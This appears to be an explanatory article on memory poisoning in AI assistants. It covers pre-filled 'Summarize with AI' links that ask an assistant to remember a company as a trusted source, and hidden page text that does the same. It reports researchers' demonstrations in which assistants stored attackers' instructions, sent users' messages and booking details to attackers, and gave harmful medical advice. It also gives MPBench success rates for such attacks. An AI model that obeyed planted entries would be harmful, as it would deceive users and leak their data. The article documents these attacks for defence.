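# Planting Lasting Source Preferences in AI Assistants' Memory

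## How AI assistants remember things between conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot keep some information after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. This persistent memory consists of memory entries, each a single fact, preference or instruction, such as the user's job or a wish for short answers. Most entries come from the user's own chats. A planted entry comes from a third party's instruction, without the user's informed agreement. Security researchers call planting such entries memory poisoning.

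Microsoft's security researchers describe a fictional finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button is a pre-filled link, which opens an assistant with a prompt already written in the link's address. A hidden instruction in the prompt makes the assistant store a firm called Relecloud in its memory as the best cloud provider to recommend. Weeks later, the executive has forgotten the click, but the entry is still in memory. The executive asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers, it returns a detailed analysis that strongly recommends Relecloud, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract.

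### Why a model needs outside storage

A language model produces each answer from the text it receives at that moment. This text is called the context, and the context window is the maximum amount the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The context includes the conversation so far, any documents the user attached, and the system prompt, which the developer places before the user's first message. Chatting does not change the model itself, so a new conversation starts with nothing from the old one unless a program retrieves it from storage and adds it to the context.

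Larger context windows help only up to a point. *AgentMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems, cites evidence that models retrieve information less accurately when it is far from the start or end of a long context. A user's data may also be too large to fit. Gemini 3 has a window of 1 million tokens, but Venkatachary (2026) wrote in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google white paper, that one user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Designers have therefore borrowed from computer operating systems. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes MemGPT, a memory system that treats the context window as a computer's main memory and a database as its disk, with explicit operations to move text between them.

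### What persists

The simplest kind of persistent context is the saved entry. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car", which a user can type into a settings page or mention in a chat. Assistants also save entries without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, cites an earlier finding that users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. An entry the user doesn't remember requesting is therefore quite normal, and on its own is weak evidence of tampering.

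Custom instructions are standing guidance that the user writes in the settings, such as "always answer formally." They work much like saved entries once they are in the context, but an outsider has fewer ways to add one because the user normally types them by hand.

Summaries built from past chats are harder to keep track of. ChatGPT began to draw on users' whole chat histories in April 2025. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025), a programmer, described asking it for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume. The picture unexpectedly included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives. ChatGPT said it had added the sign partly because Willison had mentioned the town before. The same background knowledge spoiled Willison's test of whether a model could work out a location from a photograph alone.

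Many assistants also let users group chats and reference files into projects. A project's files are persistent context, since every chat in the project can use them. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT offers a project-only setting that stops memory from passing into or out of the project.

Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, email or files, often write notes for themselves. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) describes agents such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer. These agents keep their memory in a lasting store, such as a file named MEMORY.md, and append what each round of work produced. Anthropic offers developers a similar memory tool, with which Claude creates, reads, updates and deletes files and checks them before it starts a task.

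Users may not see everything an assistant has stored. Jarin and colleagues distinguish visible memory, which the user can inspect, from internal memory, which may stay hidden. In their tests in June and July 2026, visible memory showed on average about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored.

### Writing, storing, retrieving and answering

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reduce the life of an entry to two equations. The first covers the conversation in which the system writes it:

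M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

Here M is the memory bank, the full set of entries before the conversation. U is the input, a pair (q, d) made up of the user's query q and any attached material d, such as a web page. W is the memory writer, which takes the input and the existing entries and returns whatever new entries it judges worth keeping, possibly none. The sign ∪ stands for union, so M' is the old set with the new entries added. The second equation covers a later conversation:

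y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects entries from M' based on U'. G is the language model, which generates the response y.

In the finance chief's case, U contains the button's prompt and W returns the entry about Relecloud. Weeks later, U' is the question about cloud suppliers, R retrieves the entry, and G generates its analysis with the entry in context. The original input U does not appear in the second equation, so the blog post and the button affect the answer only through the stored entry. Closing the page or the old conversation therefore makes no difference.

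A planted entry can fail to be stored, retrieved or used, and a separate rate measures success at each stage. The injection rate is the share of attempts that get the intended entry into memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later conversations in which the system brings the entry back into the context. Among conversations with the entry in context, the usage rate is the share in which it changes what the assistant says or does.

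The union sign is a simplification because it implies that memory can only grow. Copilot merges related entries and updates outdated ones. ChatGPT can change a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into a note that the user went. A planted entry may therefore be reworded or removed.

**Who writes the memory.** In one common design, the model that talks with the user also writes the memory. It has a memory tool, a function it can call during a conversation to save text. ChatGPT's saved memories, launched in April 2024, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system wrote them only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember" something. Cues can also come from text that the user pastes in. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that happened to contain such phrases before giving the assistant an ordinary task, storage of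 personal details rose by 25% in Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini compared with chats without the cues.

The alternative is a separate manager program, such as Mem0. The assistant only answers, and the manager reads the exchange and selects what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues point out a security drawback. The manager runs on its own schedule, and by then the hostile text is already in the material it processes, so it is too late to apply a defence in real time. A tool call happens during the conversation, where the product can show the user a notice.

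**How entries come back.** The simplest form of R returns every entry. *AMemGym* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, includes a design in which a model writes the entries and all of them stay in the context. Seo and colleagues describe agents' memory files that work the same way, with their contents going into the system prompt without a retrieval request. According to an investigation by Johann Rehberger, reported by Willison, ChatGPT's 2025 chat summary also went into every new chat. Returning everything takes up space in the context window, so it suits small memories. It also puts a planted entry in every conversation, whatever the subject.

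Similarity search is more selective. An embedding model converts each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the user's new question the same way, compares it with the stored lists (often by the cosine of the angle between them) and puts the closest few entries into the context. The general method of fetching text before generating an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An entry's wording strongly affects when it is retrieved. An entry that mentions cloud infrastructure is likely to be retrieved for a question about cloud suppliers, but not in a chat about dinner. Pulipaka and colleagues used this by having a model rewrite their planted entries until the entries' lists were closer to those of questions a user would probably ask.

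A system can also use another model to select the entries that would help with a request. This model can find connections that a similarity score might miss, but its choices are harder to predict from an entry's wording. Google's "context packing" is similar. It identifies suitable personal information and synthesises it into the model's working memory. For example, a request for restaurants near the user's hotel triggers a search of recent emails for the trip and a search for past restaurant reservations.

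### What the main assistants did in late 2026

ChatGPT combines several of these designs. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a response and does not search the history every time. Its newer "improved memory" maintains a broad summary, while a legacy version keeps a list of separate items; some users can switch between them. The summary comes from a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which synthesises memory from many conversations. OpenAI introduced dreaming in April 2025 and began rolling out a rebuilt version in early June 2026. Memory can also shape the queries that ChatGPT sends to a web search, so a stored entry could bias an answer before the model has read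 any results.

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Its older design, still available on Enterprise plans, summarises a user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to each new conversation outside a project. In the newer design, which Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* described in late August 2026, Claude saves individual topics during the chat, whether or not the user asks. Each topic is a short file that the user can open and edit, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, an Anthropic announcement online by August 2026. Anthropic's agent, Cowork, shares this memory when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic's description does not specify whether all topic files enter the context or only some. Searching past chats is a separate feature for paying users. It uses RAG and appears in the conversation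 as a tool call. Willison found that it has two tools, one for searching by content and one for fetching recent chats.

According to Google's January 2026 white paper, Gemini retrieves personal data through tool calls and similarity search, then uses context packing to fit the results into its context window. In March 2026, Google said this feature used past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps, including Gmail, Photos and YouTube. It was then available only to adult subscribers in the United States. In mid-2026, Google said Gemini determines from the prompt whether any of these sources could help with the answer.

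Microsoft has separate versions of Copilot for work and personal use. In May 2026, Microsoft wrote that the work version keeps saved memories, details inferred from chat history and custom instructions in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. In February 2026 it had written that Copilot saves key information automatically, but by late October 2026 it described Copilot as asking first when it comes across something important, and showing a "Memory updated" notice when the user has told it to remember something. In the October description, Microsoft also wrote that saved memories become part of the context, but did not specify how Copilot selects among them. In a notice to administrators updated in September 2026, Microsoft (2025) scheduled the general release of personalisation from chat history to begin in the middle of that month. The version of the personal app available since 18 August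 2026 also has saved memories and chat history, and Microsoft can add the user's activity in Bing, Edge and MSN.

### Prompt injection and the user's apparent wishes

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its user did not knowingly give. In direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive in the prompt, which is q in the notation above. The finance chief's button worked this way, as does a prompt copied from a stranger and pasted in. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, so they are part of d. Both exploit the same weakness, which is that the model processes q and d together as text and can treat a sentence from an untrusted source as a command.

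Once W has saved such an instruction, a later model has even less reason to reject it. Memory is meant to hold what the user wants, and Seo and colleagues note that agents receive recalled entries as trusted context. The wording often makes an entry more believable too. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page gets an assistant to store the statement that "the user prefers Brand X drinks". Unless the system also records where the entry came from, the model in a later conversation has only that sentence, which looks just like one the user might have dictated.

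Developers also want their models to act on stored memories. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to a user who once mentioned being vegetarian. A model that questioned every stored preference would probably do badly on such a test.

Models can attribute a preference to the wrong person even without an attacker. Venkatachary lists one such case among Gemini's known problems. The model finds a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets in the user's email and starts suggesting similar concerts nearby, but the user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother.

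## Links that tell an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source

The button that the finance chief clicked is an ordinary web link, and anyone who can edit a web page can make one. Suppose a fictitious company, Norvale, sells invoicing software and puts a button labelled "Summarize with AI" under a post about late payments on its blog.

The link behind the button starts with the web address of an assistant, such as ChatGPT, followed by a question mark, a short name (usually "q", for query) and an equals sign. The name labels a URL parameter, a slot through which an address passes a value to a website. Norvale fills the slot with a prompt that gives the blog post's address and asks the assistant to summarise the post and to remember Norvale as a "trusted source" on invoicing.

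The parameter is a convenience. Hunner (2024), a programmer, used it in July 2024 to set up browser shortcuts that sent questions typed in the address bar straight to ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. Marketers later found that a link on a web page could set the same parameter.

Microsoft calls the added request hidden. It is hard to notice mainly because the button's label mentions only a summary. Hovering over the button shows the full address, but web addresses cannot contain spaces, so the prompt appears as one long string with plus signs or "%20" between the words. Few people are likely to read that before they click.

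### From the click to the stored entry

Clicking the link opens the assistant in whatever account the reader is logged in to. The assistant's page decodes the prompt and puts it in the chat box, and some assistants have then sent it automatically.

The model then receives both requests in one message, as part of the user's own query (q in the earlier notation). A defence that looks for instructions only in attached material would therefore miss Norvale's request. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, an article by Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, makes the same point about defences that screen fetched web pages.

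The assistant opens the post and writes the summary. If memory is on and the model also follows the request to remember the company, it saves a note that Norvale is a trusted source on invoicing. Microsoft demonstrated the full process with a fictional site called productivityhub. After the click, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source for future recommendations. This single demonstration on one unnamed assistant shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

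The link fails if the reader closes the tab or deletes the extra request before sending the prompt. It also fails if the assistant has a filter that catches the wording, or if its memory writer classifies the request as not worth saving. It can still work if the blog post doesn't open, because the prompt already contains the company's name and the flattering description.

### Whether one click is enough

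Published accounts disagree about whether the prompt runs as soon as the user clicks the link. Reflectiz writes that link prompts run immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, "with no confirmation and no warning". Microsoft also writes that they run automatically, but in the same post it describes the prompt as filling the input field. Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, says in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that the user can run the prompt, edit it or ignore it. Much of this disagreement comes from when the accounts were written, because several assistants changed their behaviour during 2025 and 2026.

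ChatGPT used to send prompts from links automatically. The security company Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the fix took more than one attempt. OpenAI announced on 30 April that all users had it, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem remained. On 11 July OpenAI reported new protections against automatic sending. These use a header, information the browser attaches to each request, to indicate whether the request came from another website. By January 2026 ChatGPT was inserting the text without sending it, according to eeriemyxi's *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (2026). This source is only the description of a small browser add-on, but the add-on's sole purpose was to restore automatic sending.

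A link can fill in the chat box on Claude's website, but the user must press Enter to send the prompt. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how such a link could still deceive a user who read the prompt carefully. Invisible HTML tags in the link carried instructions that Claude received but the chat box did not show. Anthropic has fixed this. *PromptFiction* (Luz, July 2026) reported that in Claude's desktop app, clicking a crafted link was enough to make the assistant act. The harmful instructions could sit out of view below a harmless opening, such as a request for help with a trip. Anthropic has since fixed this too, and the app now waits for the user to press send.

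The personal version of Copilot has changed how it handles these links. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a link containing the word "Hello", which Copilot processed as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. In November 2025, a user complained in *Copilot Web App* (Jeloudev, 2025) that such links no longer filled the chat box and that starting a conversation took an extra click. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that by August 2026 an ordinary link filled the box, but the user had to press Enter. Varonis had also found a loophole that made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. It told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft closed the loophole on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's post about promotional buttons shows the ordinary Copilot link format, without the loophole.

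It isn't clear that an ordinary link can deliver a prompt to Gemini. Hunner found no support for it in 2024, and Pkg Stats' *@kanketsu/ai-share-btn*, a 2026 listing for one developer's button-making code, also reports none. A forum post, *Set prompt to aistudio via url query parameter*, describes Chrome passing prompts from its address bar to Gemini in a request header, which a plain link on a web page can't set. Yet Berry's 2025 guide for marketers, *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, gives a working format for Gemini links. The Pkg Stats listing is not fully reliable. It reports that Claude dropped support for link prompts in October 2025, but Microsoft still listed a Claude format in February 2026.

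Perplexity and Grok accept prompts from links, but it is less certain whether they submit them automatically. Reflectiz says Grok does but doesn't describe a test, and Varonis mentions earlier research on Perplexity that doesn't establish how it behaves now.

A notice that memory has changed would give the user another chance to object. Microsoft says Copilot for work shows a "Memory updated" notice after explicit requests to remember something, and a link prompt that the user sends would presumably trigger it. But when Varonis tested the personal version, instructions in a web page got into memory while the user saw a normal-looking summary and no sign of the change. That test used a page instead of a link, so it is only indirect evidence about links. In ChatGPT, dreaming builds memory in the background, so an entry might appear long after the chat in which a notice would make sense.

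| Assistant | What it does with a prompt from a link | Does it announce a new entry? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fills the box and waits (January 2026); sent it automatically in April 2025 | Not established |
| Claude, website | Fills the box and waits | Not established |
| Claude, desktop app | Fills the box and waits, since a 2026 repair | Not established |
| Copilot, personal | Fills the box and waits; Microsoft closed a loophole on 18 August 2026 | Not in Varonis' test with a web page |
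| Copilot, work | Not established | Yes, for explicit requests, according to Microsoft |
| Gemini | Sources conflict on whether it accepts one | Not established |
| Perplexity and Grok | Accept it; automatic sending not established | Not established |

Markee's description therefore better fits ChatGPT, Claude and personal Copilot in 2026, while "executes immediately" fits ChatGPT in early 2025 and Copilot before its change. Having to press send is an obstacle, but how large is unknown. A person who has just clicked a summary button expects to press send, and may not read to the end of a prompt that starts with the summary request they expected.

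### How the buttons spread

Promotional use of these links grew quickly after a blog post of 29 June 2025, *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025). Yesilyurt, a marketer whose traffic from Google was falling, wanted readers' assistants to become a new source of visitors and proposed that websites put AI buttons next to their buttons for sharing on X or LinkedIn. Yesilyurt named the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable".

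It gave sample links for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI Mode, each worded slightly differently. The Claude link included a request to remember Yesilyurt's site as a "go-to source", and the ChatGPT link included a request to associate the site with expertise. Yesilyurt compared the method to building an email list. A shop could run a campaign before Black Friday, using newsletters and QR codes on television, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the sales began.

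Much of the post was milder than this. Its sample buttons for recipe sites, estate agents and software manuals had prompts for ingredient substitutions, an analysis of a property or an explanation of some code, and none of these prompts mentioned memory. So a website can offer AI buttons, and even use Yesilyurt's templates, without trying to plant a preference in an assistant's memory.

Yesilyurt offered screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as evidence that the method worked, but the post did not compare pages with and without the buttons. Its chronology is also odd, because Yesilyurt wrote that the idea had come "today" but also described a trial on the 20 most visited pages that went well and then expanded to the whole site.

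OpenAI reported its lasting fix for automatic sending twelve days after the post appeared. A click on one of the first CiteMET buttons may well have been enough to send the prompt to ChatGPT, with no further action by the user.

Yesilyurt released a free WordPress plugin and a link generator with the first post, which also pointed to a plugin by French developers. The generator's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, advertises that the method builds a brand's "presence in AI memory". Three days later, Yesilyurt (2025) reported in *CiteMET Method Part 2* that hundreds of people had commented or made contact, some with screenshots of buttons they had already installed. Another plugin had appeared by then. The second post also recommended ending articles with notes addressed to AI systems.

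Microsoft later singled out LLMrefs' *citemet*, a package on npm, a public registry where developers share JavaScript code. LLMrefs sells a service that tracks how brands rank in AI search. A developer gives the package a page address, a brand name and a prompt template, and it returns a link for each assistant, including Meta AI and Mistral as well as the better-known ones. In the guide on the LLMrefs site, Berry recommends a template that asks the assistant for a summary and asks it to remember the brand as an expert or authoritative source. Berry warns against cruder wording such as "Ignore all previous instructions", saying that AI platforms detect it.

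Berry also speculates that shared content could end up in the data that companies use to train future models, so that the benefit would outlast any one user's memory. The guide includes no measurements to support this. Markee tells bloggers that the buttons don't retrain models and that anything an assistant remembers applies to only one user.

By 2026 site owners could add such links without writing code. AInauten's *AI SUMMARY WIDGET* is a free generator that requires no account, and Markee names Feast, Hubbub and Shareaholic as suppliers of plugins that had helped hundreds of bloggers start experimenting. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, however, called the added request bad for users, since they can't tell from the link that it is about to go into ChatGPT's memory.

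### What Microsoft found in 60 days of email links

The best evidence that companies use such prompts is a study that Microsoft's Defender security team published in February 2026. The team reviewed AI-related links that it saw in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" elsewhere in the post) from 31 companies, all aimed at influencing an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, online software, marketing agencies, food and recipe sites, and business services.

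All the prompts included a lasting instruction, with phrases such as "remember", "in future conversations" or "as a trusted source". Most of the examples Microsoft printed follow Norvale's pattern of requesting a summary and then a memory, but they differ in how much they claim. An education service wanted to be a trusted source "for citations", a financial blog wanted to be the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency, and a planning service wanted to be "the universal lead platform" for events. The most aggressive prompts made no pretence of source quality and put whole passages of advertising into memory, including product features and selling points.

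Every case involved a real company, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Many of the websites looked professional, and one company sold security products. However, one prompt promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known website, which comes closer to ordinary deception.

Microsoft also worries that an assistant that has stored a site's whole domain as authoritative may trust text that strangers have posted there, including hostile instructions. Many of these sites have comment sections or forums. The risk is plausible, but the post does not report a case of it.

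Microsoft counted the distinct prompts it saw in links. It did not report how many emails carried them, how many people clicked, how many assistants stored an entry, or whether any later answer changed. One of the search queries it published for security teams finds users who clicked such links, so customers with the right product could count clicks, but the post gives no results from that query. It also doesn't give the total number of AI-related links reviewed, so readers can't tell whether the 50 prompts were a large or a tiny share.

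The sample also comes from email, whereas most people would see these buttons on web pages. Such a link gets into email only when a company puts it in a newsletter or someone forwards it. The 31 companies are therefore probably an undercount of those using the method, but this sample can't show by how much.

The post's examples of harm are scenarios that Microsoft labels as illustrations. In one, a small business loses its reserves after an assistant with a planted memory entry recommends cryptocurrency. In another, an assistant doesn't tell a parent about an online game's unmoderated chat. Microsoft also notes that the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot.

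### Two cases from Reflectiz, and no wider count

Reflectiz looked at web pages directly and described two companies in detail without naming them. It has a commercial interest, since its article recommends its own product, which detects links that tell an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts it quotes are still useful evidence of what companies write in these links.

A company that sells software for managing users' consent to data collection had buttons on its blog for summarising posts with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Grok. The prompt behind them contained a request for a summary, then one to "tag it as a source of expertise for future reference". Reflectiz points out the irony of a consent business trying to change people's assistants without their consent. But the wording is less clear than this implies, because "it" could refer to the article or the whole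 site, and "tag" may or may not lead an assistant to write a memory entry.

The case is stronger for the other company, which sells web security software. On pages comparing itself with competitors, it invited readers to ask AI instead of taking its word. The prompt behind the Grok button was a request to summarize only the company's own blog post and then save the company's domain as a trusted source for security questions. Every comparison page had the same text with a different competitor's name. Even if Grok stored nothing, a reader who wanted a neutral second opinion would get a summary of the company's own argument.

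Reflectiz contrasts both with a payment company whose button contained only a favourable question about its product. That prompt may slant one answer, but it contains no instruction to remember anything. The article also includes sample replies in which an assistant favours a vendor stored in its memory, but it doesn't describe a test that produced them.

There appears to be no published count of how many websites use these prompts. The closest is an informal check in *A.I. Responses Under the Influence of Marketers*, on the blog Pixel Envy, which easily found a dozen live examples using only the details in Microsoft's post. The dozen doesn't include the website in Microsoft's screenshot, which offered buttons for six assistants, according to The Decoder. The check suggests that the practice is common enough to find without special tools, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is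 across the web.

### Whether the buttons pay off for publishers

The most detailed publisher figures come from Leite's Culinaria, a long-running food blog that added AI buttons and short on-page summaries in June 2025. Markee compared the blog's traffic from November 2025 through March 2026 with the same months a year earlier. Sessions from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835, nearly eight times as many, while those from Gemini rose from 51 to 305 and those from Perplexity from 197 to 238.

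These growth rates are impressive, but 1,835 sessions over five months is only about twelve a day. The figures also don't show that assistants remembered the site.

The comparison has no control group, so any growth in people's use of ChatGPT over the year would raise the figure with or without buttons. Growth also differed between assistants in a way the buttons don't explain. Perplexity has accepted link prompts since at least 2024, yet its visits grew by only 21%, while visits for Gemini, which may not accept them at all, grew almost sixfold. If the buttons were behind the increase, Perplexity's visits would probably have grown more than Gemini's.

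The clicks also fit poorly with a memory effect. On recipe pages, readers clicked the buttons for ingredient substitutions 5,416 times, scaling a recipe 1,640 times and dietary changes 1,531 times. They clicked "summarize" 745 times, about 8% of the total for these four. Markee also does not say that the blog's prompts contained a request to remember it. The sample prompt with such a request comes from a different food site, Platter Talk. Some of the extra visits could also have come directly from clicks, if readers asked ChatGPT about a recipe and then followed its link back to the page. Analytics software would count those as visits from ChatGPT even with memory switched off.

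Markee credits the on-page summaries with most of the benefit, based on two popular recipe pages. On the page with a summary and buttons, clicks from search rose 36% and the average search position improved from 18.7 to 7.3. On the page with buttons alone, clicks fell 17%, which gives little reason to think the buttons help. However, two pages are too few to separate the effect of the summaries from everything else that affects a recipe's popularity, and search rankings don't show what assistants have stored in memory. Markee reports no evidence that buttons directly improve Google rankings or citations by assistants at scale.

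A publisher's gain would also be limited even if every entry were stored. Each entry affects only one reader's assistant, and that reader has already found the site, while a better search ranking reaches people who have never heard of it. An entry is worth most to a company like Norvale, for which one later purchase may justify many unused entries, and much less to a recipe blog that earns a little from each visit.

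A publisher could test for a memory effect at little expense. It could show half of its readers a button whose prompt includes the request to remember, show the other half the same button without that request, and count how often each group returned to its site from that assistant over the following months.

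## Instructions placed in pages, files and posts that an assistant reads

Norvale could also make its request without a button, by hiding it in the blog post as white text on a white background. When a reader pastes in the address and asks for a summary, the assistant reads the whole post, including the hidden request to remember Norvale as a trusted source. It may save that to memory while writing the summary, even though the reader typed nothing about memory.

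In the earlier notation, a link puts the request in q, the user's own message, while hidden text puts it in d, the material that comes with the message. Hidden text leaves nothing suspicious in the chat box for the user to notice and delete. It can also sit in a shared document, an email, an image or a comment, so its author doesn't need to own the website. But the request no longer appears to come from the user, so a system that tracked the source of each piece of text could refuse storage requests from web pages.

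### Rehberger's demonstrations on ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024, about a month after ChatGPT's saved memories launched. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three tests. In one, Rehberger referred during a chat to a Google Doc that contained a list of things to remember. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory and used these memories in a new conversation. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked.

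Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT at first refused to write to memory after reading one, and Rehberger got past this only a few times. Rehberger concluded that no fixed rule stopped the assistant from using its memory after reading outside text, and that the protection depended on a model recognising the instructions. When the method worked, it could create dozens of memory entries at once or delete all existing ones. The user's main warning was a "Memory updated" notice above the reply, which opened a list of the changes.

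OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. The label suggests that the model behaved badly, which better training might correct, and not that the product had a flaw. Rehberger disagreed, because a stranger's document could change the data in a user's account and affect every later conversation.

In a later Embrace The Red post, *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a document planted a false memory that the user wanted the same maintenance message in reply to every question. ChatGPT then gave that reply in every chat until the user deleted that memory. In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration in which a web page stored an instruction to send all of the user's later messages, and ChatGPT's replies, to an attacker's server.

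OpenAI fixed part of this problem in September 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the update to the Mac app closed the channel that carried the data out, but websites and documents could still write arbitrary entries to memory. The fix does not stop promotional entries, because an entry that names a favourite supplier can influence the assistant's answers without sending data anywhere.

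### A summary and a shared file

ChatGPT wrote Rehberger's entries during the chat, where the user could see a notice. In October 2025, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* described a case with no such notice. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a service for developing AI applications. When memory is switched on, a Bedrock agent has a model summarise the conversation at the end of each session. The summary then becomes part of the agent's system instructions in later sessions, for up to 365 days.

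The attack began with a web page about national parks that had instructions hidden below the visible text. The user asked the assistant to read the page and got an ordinary, helpful answer, because the hidden text was aimed at the model that would later write the summary. That model stored the user's real travel plans and, next to them, the attacker's instructions under the invented heading "validation goal". When the user booked a trip several days later, the agent made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker.

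Unit 42 used Amazon's default templates but left Bedrock's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off, and it reports no success rate. It says the weakness is not specific to Bedrock, while Amazon said developers can easily reduce the risk by turning the filter on. ChatGPT's dreaming could store a hidden instruction in the same way if its model receives the pages the assistant read as well as the user's words.

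By 2025 OpenAI had put some limits on ChatGPT's memory. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, reports that ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat once it had used a connected app. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected app. A file the user shared in the chat could also still change memory.

In Radware's demonstration, a file with instructions that looked legitimate led ChatGPT to store two standing rules in its memory. One was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker could presumably change the assistant's instructions later by sending a new email, without touching its memory again. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.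 Altering the medical history is closer to planting a source preference than stealing data is, because the false entry changed what the assistant told its user.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025. It says an improved version worked every time but does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware does not describe what the fix changed, so it is unclear whether an uploaded file can still write to ChatGPT's memory.

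### Four channels and nine weaknesses

Each of these demonstrations tested one attack on one product. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the whole problem for agents. They assume an outsider who can only place text where the agent will read it, and who cannot see the agent's memory, does not know which model it runs on and cannot write messages as the user.

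They identify four channels through which that text can become a memory entry:

- **Explicit instruction.** The text tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves exactly that. Rehberger's Google Doc worked this way.
- **System prompt.** The developer has given the agent a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model judges that something in the text qualifies. The text doesn't need to contain a command.
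- **Compaction.** When a conversation gets too long or ends, the agent condenses it into memory. Unit 42's travel assistant fits here.
- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes down the steps as a reusable skill, including any step that an outsider slipped in.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. Two are in the developer's prompts, which define what to save only vaguely and don't tell the model to leave out untrusted sources when it condenses a conversation (compaction). The other five are in the agent's architecture. Once the agent decides to save an entry, nothing checks the entry before it is saved. Text from every source shares one context. An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying a long enough document. Nothing checks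 new skills either, and an agent that refines its own skills will treat a harmful step as proven once it has run without an error.

Dash and colleagues then built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. In each case the agent did an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email, and the material contained the attack. The injection rate is the share of cases in which a judge model then found the intended entry in the agent's memory. In a new session the agent got a related question, and the judge checked whether its response reflected the entry. The table lists this second rate as the "later effect" and not, as in the paper, the "retrieval rate", because an entry counts only if the agent both retrieves and uses it. This rate covers only cases in which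 the agent had stored the entry.

| Attack class | What the material contains | OpenClaw: injection rate | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: injection rate | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An order to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | An order that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition | One claim in several wordings, so that compaction keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
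| Plausible fact | A false statement with no order | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past task that went well | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Skill procedure | A workflow with a harmful step | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

About 5% of attempts succeeded from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results. Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and puts its memory into the system prompt of every session. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw looks in memory only when it decides to run a search.

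On OpenClaw, an outright order to save something succeeded in 18% of cases, while an order to save it only after the user said "yes" succeeded in 68%. The second may have worked better because the save followed something the user had said.

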